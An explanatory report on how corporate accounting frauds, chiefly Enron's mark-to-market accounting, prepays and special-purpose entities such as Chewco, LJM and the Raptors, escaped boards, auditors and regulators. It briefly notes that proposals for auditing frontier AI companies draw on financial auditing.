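# Corporate frauds hidden in complexity that boards and auditors could not follow

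## How companies are supervised and how accounts can mislead

Accounting fraud is the deliberate misstatement of a company's published accounts. Some of the largest frauds lasted for years even though directors, auditors and regulators were responsible for checking the figures. Enron, an American energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after reporting profits it had not earned and keeping debts out of its accounts. Parmalat, an Italian dairy group that collapsed in 2003, and Satyam, an Indian software-services company whose chairman confessed in 2009, had both reported bank balances that did not exist. Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and endoscopes, admitted in 2011 that it had concealed investment losses since the 1990s. Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in 2020 when nobody could find €1.9 billion of its cash.

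A common explanation for why such frauds went unnoticed is that the companies had grown too complex for their overseers to follow. This explanation also matters outside finance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the companies building the most capable AI systems, and part of its design comes from financial auditing. Whether complexity was the reason overseers missed the frauds depends on what each of them could see and on what an audit can establish.

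### Why owners need overseers

The shareholders of a large company own it but do not run it. There may be hundreds of thousands of them, and most have neither the time nor the skill to manage a business, so they delegate. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the standard description of this arrangement, in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and hands over some power to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always serve the principal's. The principal can spend money on watching the agent (monitoring costs), and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct (bonding costs). The agent's decisions will still diverge somewhat from the principal's interests, and Jensen and Meckling call the cost of this divergence the residual loss. Their paper opens with Adam Smith, who doubted in 1776 that directors managing other people's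 money would guard it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners guarding their own.

Supervising a company is hard because its managers know more about it than its shareholders do, which economists call information asymmetry. A finance director can look at any contract or bank account on any working day. Shareholders see accounts only a few times a year, and the finance director's own staff prepare them. If the finance director's bonus or share options depend on reported profit, the finance director also has a reason to mislead shareholders.

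Jensen and Meckling's theory also explains why managers would hire auditors and accept lenders' restrictions even if no law required it. Investors pay less for shares in a company they cannot check, so an honest manager gains by submitting to inspection. But a dishonest manager gains at least as much from an auditor's signature on false accounts, and cannot carry out a sizable fraud without one.

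### Who watches, and who pays them

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints, pays and can dismiss the top managers. Most boards meet several times a year and rely largely on papers that managers have written. A smaller group of directors, the audit committee, oversees the accounts and deals with the outside auditor. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing rules that most countries outside the United States follow. Under its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), managers and directors share the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud, and directors must consider whether managers might override the company's controls. When top managers commit the fraud, that responsibility falls to the directors.

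The outside auditor is an accounting firm that examines the company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. It can ask for any document and question any employee. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, sets the rules for auditors of listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the auditor's basic obligation is to protect investors, and this obligation comes before its relationship with the company's managers. But the company pays the auditor's fee, and an auditor that displeases the company may lose a longtime client.

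Securities regulators, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), receive companies' published accounts and can demand corrections and take offenders to court, but they do not check most accounts themselves. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a report by staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, described an SEC with a relatively small staff that relied on private "gatekeepers", chiefly boards and auditors, as the first restraint on fraud. The committee staff thought the SEC had reason to doubt those gatekeepers well before Enron fell. Restatements, which are formal corrections to published accounts, rose from three in 1981 to 270 in 2001. Stricter policing may explain part of the rise, but many audited figures had still turned out to be wrong.

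Lenders want their money back, so they often write limits on further borrowing into the loan, and they can ask a borrower for information that shareholders never see. Rating agencies grade the chance that a company will repay its debts, usually for a fee from that company. Securities analysts study companies and advise investors to buy or sell. Many work for investment banks that also want to sell services to those companies. The Senate committee's staff found this conflict of interest to be widespread.

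Short sellers are the exception because they profit from bad news. A short seller borrows a share, sells it for $100, for example, and later buys one to return to the lender. Before borrowing costs, the short seller makes $40 if the price falls to $60 and loses $100 if it doubles. Short sellers have no right to see a company's internal information. They have a strong motive to look for fraud, but also a motive to allege it where there is none.

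### What an audit does

An auditor works backwards from the accounts to the evidence. The sales figure is the total of thousands of invoices, and each invoice should be matched by an order, a delivery and eventually a payment. Nobody can check them all, so auditors test a sample. If 5% of a company's invoices are false and the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. If only 1% are false, that chance rises to 55%. Auditors therefore examine the largest items individually and sample the rest. This works well against honest mistakes scattered through the books, but much less well against someone who can produce a forged invoice for whichever item the auditor chooses.

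Auditing standards recognize that auditors can be deceived. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, audits rarely involve authenticating documents, and auditors are not trained as experts in doing so. Managers can sign a side agreement that changes the terms of a contract without telling the auditor. Several employees, sometimes with an outside party, can give the same false explanation. The IAASB considers fraud by managers harder to detect than fraud by ordinary employees, because managers can alter the records and override the controls that would catch anyone else. Auditors also depend on managers for estimates, such as the value of an unsold building. As a modest check under the standards, auditors compare earlier estimates with what later happened.

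The strongest ordinary defence is confirmation, in which the auditor checks a figure directly with an outsider, for example by writing to a bank about a balance. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) requires the auditor to select the items, send the requests and receive the answers, so that nobody at the company can intercept or alter them. The auditor may leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, which gives better evidence than asking the bank to agree to a printed figure. Confirmation works only if the request reaches a real and honest bank officer. At Parmalat and Satyam, forged confirmations ended up in the auditors' files.

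American auditors have had to confirm customers' unpaid bills since 1939, after the drug company McKesson & Robbins reported stock and customer debts that did not exist. The requirement to confirm cash held by third parties, or to check it directly at the source, came much later. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023) lists it as new, and the PCAOB applied it only to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Many larger firms already recommended or required this step in their own manuals. The American Institute of CPAs, which sets standards for other American audits, approved a similar requirement in May 2026 (Bramwell, *AICPA's Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards*, 2026).

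The auditor offers "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning none large enough to matter to investors. Both standard-setters define reasonable assurance as a high level of confidence, short of certainty, and neither attaches a percentage to it. A properly conducted audit can therefore miss a fraud. The IAASB adds that these limits do not excuse an auditor who settles for unpersuasive evidence, and much of the argument after any scandal is about whether the auditor did so.

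The public expects more of auditors than an audit provides, a difference that Carl Liggio, a lawyer for an accounting firm, named the "expectation gap" in 1974. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a professional body, commissioned a survey of 11,000 people in 11 countries for *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019). Only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's role, while 35% expected auditors always to detect and report any fraud, and 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job. The 34% figure probably exaggerates public ignorance, because the survey counted as wrong the answer that an auditor "verifies" that accounts contain no material mistakes, rather than giving an opinion on it. The answers on fraud are harder to explain this way, because even among those who described the role correctly, only 46% accepted that auditors will sometimes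 miss a material fraud.

ACCA, an accountants' body, has an interest in blaming public misunderstanding, but it concedes that some in the profession have used the gap between what the public expects and what auditors do as a reason to do nothing. It distinguishes what the public misunderstands from what auditors fail to do even though standards require it. Between 2014 and 2017, regulators inspecting audits found the most shortcomings in a few areas, including estimated values, revenue recording and audits of groups of companies.

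### A profit without cash

An invented example shows why those areas are troublesome. A pump maker starts the year with 50 million in cash and no debt. During the year it delivers pumps, bills customers 100 million for them, and pays 80 million in costs. Customers have paid only 60 million by the end of the year. Accountants count a sale when the company earns it, even if the customer pays later, so the company reports a profit of 20 million although its cash has fallen by 20 million. The difference of 40 million, which customers still owe, is known as accruals.

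In December the company signs a ten-year maintenance contract. Its managers estimate that the future profits are worth 30 million today and, where the rules permit, they book the whole amount at once. Under this method, called mark-to-market accounting, the company carries the contract at its current estimated value and reports changes in that value as profit or loss. Reported profit is now 50 million, although customers have paid nothing more. If the managers had assumed annual profits a fifth lower, the contract would have added 24 million instead of 30.

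The company still needs money, so it sets up a separate legal entity. The entity borrows 40 million from a bank, with the company's guarantee, and uses the loan to buy the company's unpaid bills. The effect on the company's accounts depends on whether it consolidates the entity, which means including the entity's assets, debts and results in its own.

| Millions | Sales alone | With the contract | Entity left out | Entity consolidated |
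|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported profit | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Cash from the year's business | −20 | −20 | +20 | −20 |
| Accruals | 40 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Debt shown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If the company leaves the entity out of its accounts, the 40 million looks like money from customers and the debt does not appear. An investor who sensibly compared profit with cash would have worried about the earlier figures but would now relax, even though the company must still repay the bank if the customers do not pay. If the company consolidates the entity, its accounts show the loan. Companies must generally consolidate entities they control, but what counts as control can be disputed. Under American rules of the 1990s, a company could leave out certain entities if outsiders had supplied capital equal to at least 3% of the assets, among other conditions.

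A company can take all of these steps without lying, because customers usually do pay and long contracts often are valuable. The steps become fraudulent if the pumps never left the factory, if the managers do not believe their own estimate, or if the supposedly independent outsiders are acting for the company.

### Two ways to hide a fraud

Managers can hide the truth in a real corporate structure so complex that few people will work through it. Enron is the usual example. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation found that the company had formed 3,500 entities, 441 of them in the Cayman Islands, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. In such cases, much of the evidence is in filings and contracts, but it is hard to read. Managers can also tell a simple lie that nobody checks, such as a false bank balance. A bank balance is about the simplest item in a set of accounts,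 and a false one goes undetected only until someone gets an answer from the bank itself.

In a 2007 *New Yorker* article, Malcolm Gladwell distinguished puzzles, which a missing fact would solve, from mysteries. A mystery requires judgment because there are too many facts rather than too few, according to the passage quoted by Farnam Street (2012). A large company can contain both, and people disagree about which mattered more even at Enron. Gladwell thought Enron was better treated as a mystery, as Grammich (2007) noted in *Gladwell on Enron*. The columnist Joe Nocera objected that Enron's executives had simply lied about the state of its broadband business. Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive, once skipped remarks about that business's troubles in his script for a call with investors. Nocera argued that close reading could not have revealed this, in a reply reported in Talking Biz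 News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007). The two positions are compatible if they concern different parts of Enron, and Nocera's example is strong evidence for his view of the broadband business.

### Three questions for every case

Gladwell and Nocera were both asking what an outside investor could have known. Directors, auditors and regulators had powers that investors lacked, and they may also have known enough and done nothing. The Senate committee's staff wrote that virtually none of Enron's overseers had detected its problems or, if they had, they did nothing about them. Failing to detect a problem is very different from failing to act on it, so three separate questions are worth asking about each overseer in each case.

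A fraud was too complex for the board and auditors to understand only if a competent person with the full documents and a reasonable amount of time would still have missed it. In that case, more expertise would help, as would a rule against structures that nobody can follow.

*Were they not shown?* This question covers cases in which forgery, concealment or collusion kept information from overseers. If an overseer could have obtained the information by asking, as when an auditor never asked a bank that would have answered, the case belongs under the next question.

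Failing to act on a warning is the easiest charge to make against an overseer in hindsight. The PCAOB points out that a missing contract may merely be misfiled, that unexpected figures may reflect a change in the business, and that people who report fraud are sometimes mistaken or have motives of their own. An overseer who treated every warning as proof would accuse many honest companies. The fair test is whether the overseer took the next available step to investigate the warning, such as telephoning the bank.

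## Enron's long-term contracts and profits booked in advance, 1992–2000

Enron was formed by a merger in 1985 and at first earned most of its money by transporting natural gas through pipelines. As the United States deregulated its energy industries, producers and customers gained more freedom to bargain over prices but also took on more risk. Enron offered to carry some of that risk. It could promise a power station gas at a fixed price for many years, buy the gas from producers under separate contracts, and keep the difference.

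Jeffrey Skilling, a former management consultant, joined Enron in 1990 and ran Enron Gas Services. Steve Harvey, who worked there, recalled in Political Capitalism's *Enron Ascending* that Skilling wanted to apply financial traders' methods to physical gas. Enron later traded electricity, coal, paper and internet capacity in much the same way. Its reported revenue grew from $13.3 billion in 1996 to $100.8 billion in 2000, according to the SEC Historical Society.

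### What the SEC staff accepted

Under conventional accounting, a company that signs a 20-year gas contract reports the profit year by year, as it delivers the gas. On 11 June 1991 Enron told the SEC that it wanted to use mark-to-market accounting for its gas trades instead, booking the expected profit on signing and revaluing each contract every quarter. Enron argued that it was trading gas much as a bank trades securities, and banks already used the method. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, said in a letter that the method was preferable, and another large accounting firm, Ernst & Young, wrote that it complied with accounting rules.

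According to a later account by the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, SEC staff and Enron exchanged at least eight letters, and Skilling and others from Enron met the SEC staff twice. At one point the SEC staff suggested that Enron keep its traditional accounts and publish the mark-to-market results alongside them until it knew how reliable the measurements were. Enron resisted, replying that it would calculate earnings from "known spreads and balanced positions", meaning purchases and sales that offset each other, and that little would depend on subjective judgment.

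On 30 January 1992 the SEC's chief accountant, Walter Schuetze, wrote that the SEC staff would not object to the change, starting that quarter. Schuetze had taken office that month and was a passionate supporter of valuing assets at current prices, as *Fair value in financial reporting* (Gwilliam and Jackson, 2007) notes. But the SEC also had a respectable policy reason to agree. In the 1980s, American savings banks had kept investments on their books at original cost long after the investments had lost value, which hid the banks' losses from the public.

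In his letter, Schuetze relied on Enron's assurances that it would use models based on objective data, such as actual bids and offers, where no market price existed, and that its outside auditors would be able to verify how it separated price risk from the physical side of a contract. Twelve days later Enron wrote back that it would adopt the method from the start of 1991, a year earlier than the SEC had agreed, and that the effect on 1991 earnings was not material. The SEC apparently never answered. Although its staff had identified the main danger in 1992, the SEC left the auditor to deal with it and had no procedure for checking whether Enron kept to the conditions.

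### Twenty years of profit in one day

To value a supply contract, a trader forecasts the cost of the gas in each year, subtracts it from the price the customer has agreed to pay, and discounts the result, because a dollar due in 2012 is worth less than a dollar today. The profit booked on signing is the sum over all the years:

First-day profit = Σ Q × (P − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 1 to T

Here Q is the quantity delivered each year, P the agreed price, Cₜ the forecast cost in year t, r the discount rate and T the length of the contract in years.

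Suppose a company agrees in 1992 to deliver 10 billion cubic feet of gas a year for 20 years at $2.20 per thousand cubic feet, and expects to buy and deliver it for $1.90. That estimate was plausible when gas for immediate delivery cost less than $1.75, the January price in the Oil & Gas Journal's *More Hard Times Lie Ahead for U.S. Gas Industry*. The margin is 30 cents, or $3 million a year and $60 million over the contract. At a discount rate of 8%, the first year's $3 million is worth $2.8 million today and the twentieth year's is worth $0.6 million. The company adds up the discounted values for all 20 years and books the total, $29.5 million, as profit before it has delivered any gas.

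| Assumptions | First-day profit ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| Cost $1.90, discount rate 8% | 29.5 |
| Cost 5% lower every year | 38.8 |
| Cost 5% higher every year | 20.1 |
| Cost 5% higher from year 6 onward | 23.9 |
| Discount rate 6% | 34.4 |
| Discount rate 10% | 25.5 |
| Cost 5% lower and discount rate 6% | 45.3 |

Because the margin is thin, a change of less than 10 cents in the assumed cost raises or lowers the profit by almost a third. A trader who slightly adjusts both assumptions in favor of a higher profit can increase it by more than half.

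If costs turn out higher than forecast, the company also reports the loss all at once. Suppose that after a year the expected cost rises to $2.30 for the remaining 19 years. The company will now lose $1 million a year on the contract. It must replace an asset of $28.8 million with a liability of $9.6 million, so it reports a loss of $38.4 million. Under conventional accounting, investors might have waited years to see most of that loss. An honest company that marks to market therefore gives earlier warning of bad news, which is one of the method's attractions.

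### Prices that no market supplied

An auditor could check a forecast of gas prices for the next few years against prices at which other people were willing to trade. In *Correspondence from Chairman W.J. "Billy" Tauzin and Chairman James C. Greenwood*, two senior SEC officials, Herdman and Martin (2001), told the agency's general counsel that market prices for future delivery generally extended three years ahead, and that dealers often quoted prices for the fourth and fifth years. Beyond that, a company had to estimate, and the accounting rules did not specify how, so reasonable people could arrive at widely different values for the same contract.

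In the example above, years 6 to 20 supply 59% of the first-day profit. Few buyers or sellers wanted to fix a gas price 15 years ahead, so there were hardly any trades to show the market price. Enron's traders instead valued the contracts using models that included guesses about gas prices, interest rates and the pace of deregulation. Some employees' bonuses depended on the full marked value of the deals they completed, so the company could pay them in cash for profit it might collect a decade later, if at all.

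An auditor could check the arithmetic, compare the early years with dealers' quotes and question the assumptions about later years. The Senate committee's staff noted that the large accounting firms typically had people who could evaluate such models. But nobody could look up the correct figure for year 15, and a trader's forecast could prove wrong without having been dishonest.

It is hard to tell how much of Enron's business depended on such distant forecasts. Its annual filing for 2000 listed gas contracts running up to 23 years and electricity contracts up to 24, but the average maturity of its fixed-price portfolio, weighted by volume, was only about a year and a half. Most of what Enron traded was therefore close enough for a market price to exist. Neal Batson, the examiner whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Enron, objected to particular deals that mattered to quarterly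 earnings. He did not criticize the use of the method for Enron's mainstream trading, though he had not hired experts to test the valuations.

In February 2001, Enron announced a 15-year agreement to manage energy for the drug maker Eli Lilly. KPMG Consulting valued Enron's interest at $39.7 million by discounting the expected energy savings at 8.25% and 8.5%, roughly what a company with a fairly good credit rating would pay to borrow. Batson thought these rates covered the risk of nonpayment but not the risk that the savings would never materialize. Enron transferred the interest to a separate entity for $38 million while keeping its risks and rewards. The transfer provided nearly all of the $40 million that Enron's energy services segment earned that quarter.

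By spring 2001, the same retail energy business apparently faced significant losses as it revalued contracts whose forecasts had failed, according to the Senate committee's staff. But Enron merged the loss-making activities into its much larger wholesale trading division. After filing for bankruptcy, Enron got the court's permission to abandon 700 of the retail contracts as burdensome.

### Where the cash was

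A company that books a contract's whole profit on signing has little left to report later. In its second year, the example contract adds only about $2.3 million, because the remaining payments are a year closer. To match the first year's $29.5 million, the company must sign another contract about as large, and to show growth it must sign a larger one. The first contract brings in only $3 million in cash each year. A company that signed one such contract every January would not collect $30 million in a year until the tenth year.

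In 2000, more than half of Enron's $1.41 billion pre-tax profit came from trading gains it had booked but not yet collected. Its cash flow should therefore have been well below its profit, but its annual report for that year gave the opposite impression.

| $ millions | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | 703 | 893 | 979 |
| Cash from operations | 1,640 | 1,228 | 4,779 |

This was partly because much of the cash was borrowed, as it was in the pump maker's accounts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) explains that Enron needed a good credit rating because its trading partners would deal only with a company they trusted to pay, and that it tried to meet the rating agencies' criteria by raising cash flow, lowering debt and smoothing earnings. Enron's new investments helped little, since they typically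 produced no significant cash for one to three years.

Enron filled the gap between the profits it booked and the cash it received with "prepays". In a simplified version, an entity set up by a bank pays Enron $100 million now for oil due in a year, and the entity agrees to pass that oil on to the bank. Enron separately agrees to pay the bank a fixed $107 million at the end of the year in exchange for whatever the oil is then worth. Changes in the oil price don't affect Enron overall, because it owes oil and receives the oil's market value. The arrangement is therefore a loan of $100 million that Enron repays with $107 million, but Enron recorded the money as cash from trading and the debt as a trading liability.

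Enron raised at least $8.6 billion through prepays between 1992 and 2001. Gwilliam and Jackson report that prepays accounted for virtually all of its operating cash flow in 1999 and 32% in 2000. In the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Accounting Treatment of Prepays; Effect of Enron’s Financial Statement* (2002), investigators quoted an internal memorandum from 1997 that described the purpose of the prepays as meeting cash-flow targets, not producing income. The investigators estimated that counting the prepays as loans would have lowered Enron's financial ratios to levels typical of companies with credit ratings three notches lower.

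Other items also inflated the cash figure for 2000. Customers' deposits, which Enron might have to return, rose from $44 million to almost $4.3 billion during the year. Batson excluded such changes in working capital by starting from funds flow from operations, which Enron had reported as $3.0 billion. Adjusting for the transactions he disputed turned this into an outflow of $154 million. The adjustments also reduced net income from $979 million to $42 million and raised debt from $10.2 billion to $22.1 billion. They cover much more than mark-to-market accounting, including tax deals and the special-purpose entities that Enron used to hide later losses.

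### Profit from a video service that barely existed

In July 2000 Enron announced a 20-year agreement with Blockbuster, the video rental chain, to send films to people's homes over the internet. Enron did not have the technology to do this commercially, and Blockbuster did not hold the rights to the films. Arthur Andersen nevertheless valued the agreement at $120 million to $150 million, based on assumptions about how many households would subscribe. It discounted the cash flows at 31% to 34%, far above the rates in the Eli Lilly valuation, but a high discount rate does little to correct a valuation based on imaginary income.

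Enron sold a 45% interest in the venture to an entity outside its accounts for $57 million and booked $53 million of profit. But it also signed a swap contract that entitled it to the future proceeds from that interest, and it carried the swap at market value. After Enron and Blockbuster ended their agreement in March 2001, Enron announced that it would look for other partners, raised the value of the swap by $58 million, and sold it to a second entity. Enron reported $111 million of profit from the business over two quarters and decided to close it that summer.

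CIBC, a Canadian bank, provided the outside money, investing $115.2 million in return for almost all of Enron's share of the earnings for ten years, according to Sound & Vision's *Blockbuster Baffled by Enron Claims*. Blockbuster thought the venture too insignificant to list in its profit and loss statement. The SEC later brought a case against two Enron executives, alleging that the entire $111 million was fraudulent.

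A director or auditor who did not understand the swap could still have found reason to doubt this profit by asking whether the service worked and whether anyone owned the rights to the films.

### Legitimate and abusive uses of fair value

Mark-to-market accounting is a form of fair-value accounting, whose supporters argue that current values are more useful to investors than original costs. It can also limit managers' discretion, because a company that records assets at cost can time its reported gains by choosing when to sell. Batson accepted that the method, properly used, arguably gave more relevant and reliable information for assets whose prices changed often. The accounting professor Charles Lee argued instead, in an interview (Andrews 2014, *Charles Lee*), that shareholders need accountants to keep track of an asset's history, not to forecast prices.

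Both arguments have force, but for different assets. In an active market, a company could sell an asset on the last day of the year and buy it back the next morning, so reporting the gain without selling misleads nobody. Gwilliam and Jackson observe that the method is therefore most accurate in active markets, where it is least needed. A 20-year contract may have no such buyer, and the reported gain is then only as accurate as the forecast used to calculate it.

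An estimate can still be legitimate if the managers believe it, disclose the assumptions that matter and revise it down as readily as up. Enron told investors little about its valuations except that they reflected "management's best estimate". It also recognized gains more readily than losses. It owned half of JEDI, an investment partnership that held 12 million Enron shares, and in the first quarter of 2000 it booked a $126 million gain because those shares had risen. Companies normally may not record a rise in their own shares as profit. A year later, after the shares had fallen, Enron did not record a $90 million loss on them, apparently on Andersen's advice.

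American standard-setters required mark-to-market accounting for energy trading contracts in 1998 and sharply restricted it in 2002, after Enron's collapse. A broader standard in 2006 sorted fair values into three levels: quoted prices for identical assets, values adjusted from the prices of similar assets, and values based largely on a company's own estimates. The forecast costs for years 6 to 20 of a gas contract would generally belong in the third level.

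## Enron's special-purpose entities, 1997–2001

Enron marked its investments to market, so it had to report a loss as soon as an investment fell in value. It also had more debt than it wanted rating agencies to see. From 1997 its finance department, under Andrew Fastow, tackled both problems with special-purpose entities (SPEs), several of which Fastow or a subordinate ran.

In *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) reconstructed these dealings for Enron's board. William Powers, a law school dean, and Raymond Troubh had joined the board only in the autumn of 2001. Herbert Winokur was a longtime director, so he left the judgments on the board's conduct to the other two. Their lawyers read more than 430,000 pages and interviewed more than 65 people. They could not compel anyone to talk, and Fastow and two close colleagues declined to answer most questions.

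### What an SPE is for

Ordinarily, a company uses an SPE to borrow more cheaply. It sells assets, such as loans it has made, to a trust, which pays for them with money raised from investors. The assets then belong to the trust, so the investors depend less on the company's survival and accept a lower interest rate. In *Testimony Concerning Recent Events Relating to Enron Corporation*, Herdman (2001) told Congress that SPEs could also save tax, but were so expensive to set up that companies generally used them for large sums. In another common use, an SPE would buy a building and lease it to a single tenant, as one did with Enron's Houston headquarters.

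Accountants presumed that a company should consolidate an SPE it had sponsored. By the late 1990s, the company could overcome that presumption if it met two conditions:

- An independent owner had to invest equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets and keep it at risk throughout.
- That owner, and not the company, had to control the entity.

Equity is the money that investors lose first. If an entity holds $100 million of assets, an outsider might supply $3 million and lenders $97 million. The $3 million is not at risk if somebody has guaranteed it, and it no longer counts if the outsider takes it out early. The SEC's staff regarded 3% as a minimum and thought some entities needed more. The rule was still lenient, because a 3% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the outsider's stake, and a company that has guaranteed the loans bears any further loss.

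Enron had a strong reason to use the rule. Borrowing openly for its new projects would have threatened its credit rating, and issuing stock would have spread its profit over more shares.

### Chewco borrowed its equity

In 1993 Enron formed the JEDI partnership with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares and CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash. The two controlled JEDI jointly, so Enron left JEDI's debt out of its accounts. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership and arranged to buy out CalPERS's stake in JEDI for $383 million. Without a new independent partner, Enron would have had to consolidate JEDI.

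Fastow proposed an entity called Chewco, after the *Star Wars* character Chewbacca, with himself as manager. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, who worked for him and was too junior for that requirement, took his place. Enron looked for outside investors and found none. At the end of 1997, Chewco's money came from these sources:

| Source | $ millions | Who stood to lose it |
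|---|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays, a British bank | 240 | Enron, which guaranteed the loan |
| Advance from JEDI | 132 | JEDI |
| "Equity" that Barclays lent to Chewco's owners | 11.4 | Barclays, less $6.6 million in pledged cash |
| Kopper and his domestic partner | 0.1 | Themselves |

The last two rows add up to 3% of the total. Barclays wanted to call its $11.4 million a loan and Enron wanted to call it equity, so the documents used the words "certificates" and "yield" in place of "notes" and "interest". Powers and colleagues noted that this was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also insisted on $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or 1.3% of the total. If one treats the Barclays money as the loan it was, the only equity was $125,000, nearly all of it from an Enron employee.

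Consolidation would have added $711 million to the $6.25 billion of debt Enron reported for 1997. It would also have cut that year's $105 million profit by $45 million, according to Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), a filing with the SEC. Powers and colleagues put the reduction at $28 million.

Investigators could not establish why Enron had used a structure for Chewco that so plainly failed the test, since it had every incentive to pass. Employees may have been careless or put their own interests first. When Enron bought Chewco out in 2001, the total return to Kopper and his partner on their $125,000 investment exceeded $10 million. Enron's treasurer had suggested $1 million. The Department of Justice alleged that Kopper had passed several hundred thousand dollars to Fastow through Fastow's wife and other relatives.

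### The Rhythms hedge

In March 1998 Enron paid $10 million for 5.4 million shares in Rhythms NetConnections, a young internet provider. Rhythms went public in April 1999, and by May the stake was worth about $300 million. Enron had agreed not to sell before the end of the year, and any fall in the price would reduce its reported profit.

A company in this position normally buys a hedge, a contract under which an outsider charges a fee and pays if the investment loses value. The Rhythms stake was so large and hard to trade that a commercial hedge would have been impossible or ruinously expensive. Enron also had contracts to buy its own shares at a fixed price, which had become valuable as the share price rose. Enron could not normally report that gain as profit, but Fastow and Ben Glisan, an accountant on his staff, found a way to use it to offset losses on Rhythms.

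With the board's approval, Fastow formed and managed a partnership called LJM1, which raised $15 million from affiliates of two banks. On 30 June 1999, Enron gave 3.4 million of its own shares to LJM1. LJM1 passed 1.6 million of them, along with $3.75 million in cash, to an entity called Swap Sub. In return for its shares, Enron received LJM1's promise to pay $64 million and Swap Sub's promise to buy the Rhythms shares in 2004 for $56 each, whatever they were then worth.

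If Rhythms had become worthless, Swap Sub would have owed about $302 million. Its Enron shares were worth about $130 million at that day's market price. If Rhythms fell while Enron's shares held their value, Swap Sub could pay part of the loss, but only with shares that Enron had supplied. If both fell, it could not pay even that part, and in either case no outsider took over the loss.

Swap Sub also failed the 3% test on the day it opened. It could not sell most of its Enron shares for four years, so they were worth only about $80 million to it. Its promise to Enron was a liability of $104 million, which left it with negative equity. Arthur Andersen, which had used the shares' full market price in some of its calculations, admitted in 2001 that it had been wrong to approve the structure.

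Vincent Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, told the investigators that he had advised against the deal, partly because Swap Sub held mostly Enron shares. His superior did not remember the advice. In early 2000, Kaminski's analysts estimated a 68% chance that Swap Sub would default.

Enron ended the arrangement that spring on terms generous to Swap Sub. It gave up a $207 million claim on Swap Sub and paid $27 million in cash. In return it took back Enron shares that it valued at $234 million by ignoring the restriction on selling them. With a suitable discount for that restriction, the shares were worth about $161 million. Fastow had assured the board that he would not profit from Enron's shares in this deal. But his family's foundation had put $25,000 into a partnership with an interest in Swap Sub, and about two months later the foundation received $4.5 million.

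### LJM2 and the assets that came back

In October 1999 Fastow started a larger partnership, LJM2, with $394 million in commitments from about 50 investors, including banks, an insurer and a teachers' pension fund. Its stated purpose was to buy assets quickly when Enron wanted to sell them.

Late in the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold interests in seven assets to the two LJM partnerships. It later bought back five of them, in some cases within three months, and the partnerships made a profit every time. One was a 13% stake in a troubled Brazilian power project, for which LJM1 paid $11.3 million. By reducing its holding, Enron could claim that it no longer controlled the project, and it then booked $65 million of mark-to-market profit on a related gas contract. In 2001 Enron bought the stake back for $14.4 million, although the project's problems had probably made it worth much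 less.

A sale transfers risk only if the buyer can lose money. The SEC's *Complaint* against Fastow alleged that he and Enron's chief accounting officer had a secret agreement, known as "Global Galactic", that Enron would make up any LJM loss in later deals. Fastow settled without admitting or denying the allegations but pleaded guilty to related criminal charges, according to the SEC's *Fastow To Disgorge More Than $23 Million*.

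### How a Raptor worked

In 2000 Enron extended the Rhythms idea to a large part of its investment portfolio through four structures called the Raptors. Raptor I used an entity named Talon, and its main steps were these:

1. LJM2 put $30 million in cash into Talon, to satisfy the 3% rule.
2. Enron gave Talon a $50 million promissory note, along with Enron shares and rights to shares with a market value of $537 million. Talon could not sell or hedge the shares for three years, so the parties valued them about 35% lower, at $350 million. In return, Talon promised Enron $400 million.
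3. Enron paid Talon $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at $57.50, when they were trading at $68.
4. Talon paid $41 million to LJM2.
5. Talon promised to pay Enron for any fall in the value of a group of investments, and Enron promised Talon any gains. These contracts covered investments of about $734 million.

In the third step, Enron bet that its own share price would fall sharply, which made little sense except as a way to pay LJM2. By an unwritten understanding, Talon would not insure anything until LJM2 had its money. LJM2 had therefore recovered its $30 million and made a profit before Talon took on any of Enron's risk. For accounting purposes, Enron called the $41 million LJM2 received a return on its investment and said the original $30 million was still at risk. But Fastow told his own investors that LJM2 had already received its return "of and on capital".

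LJM2 had little reason to bargain because it already had its money back. In mid-September 2000, Enron and Talon agreed to insure Enron's stake in Avici Systems, a technology company, and backdated the contract to 3 August, when Avici's shares hit their all-time high of $162.50. By mid-September the shares had fallen to $95.50. The earlier date let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses that had already happened.

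### A simplified Raptor in numbers

Suppose a company wants to insure an investment it owns, worth $150 million. It gives a new entity 4 million of its own shares, worth $200 million at the market price of $50 each. Because the entity may not sell the shares for three years, the two sides value them at $130 million, and the entity promises to pay the company that amount. An outsider puts in enough money to satisfy the 3% rule and gets it back before the insurance starts. The entity then promises to cover any fall in the investment's value.

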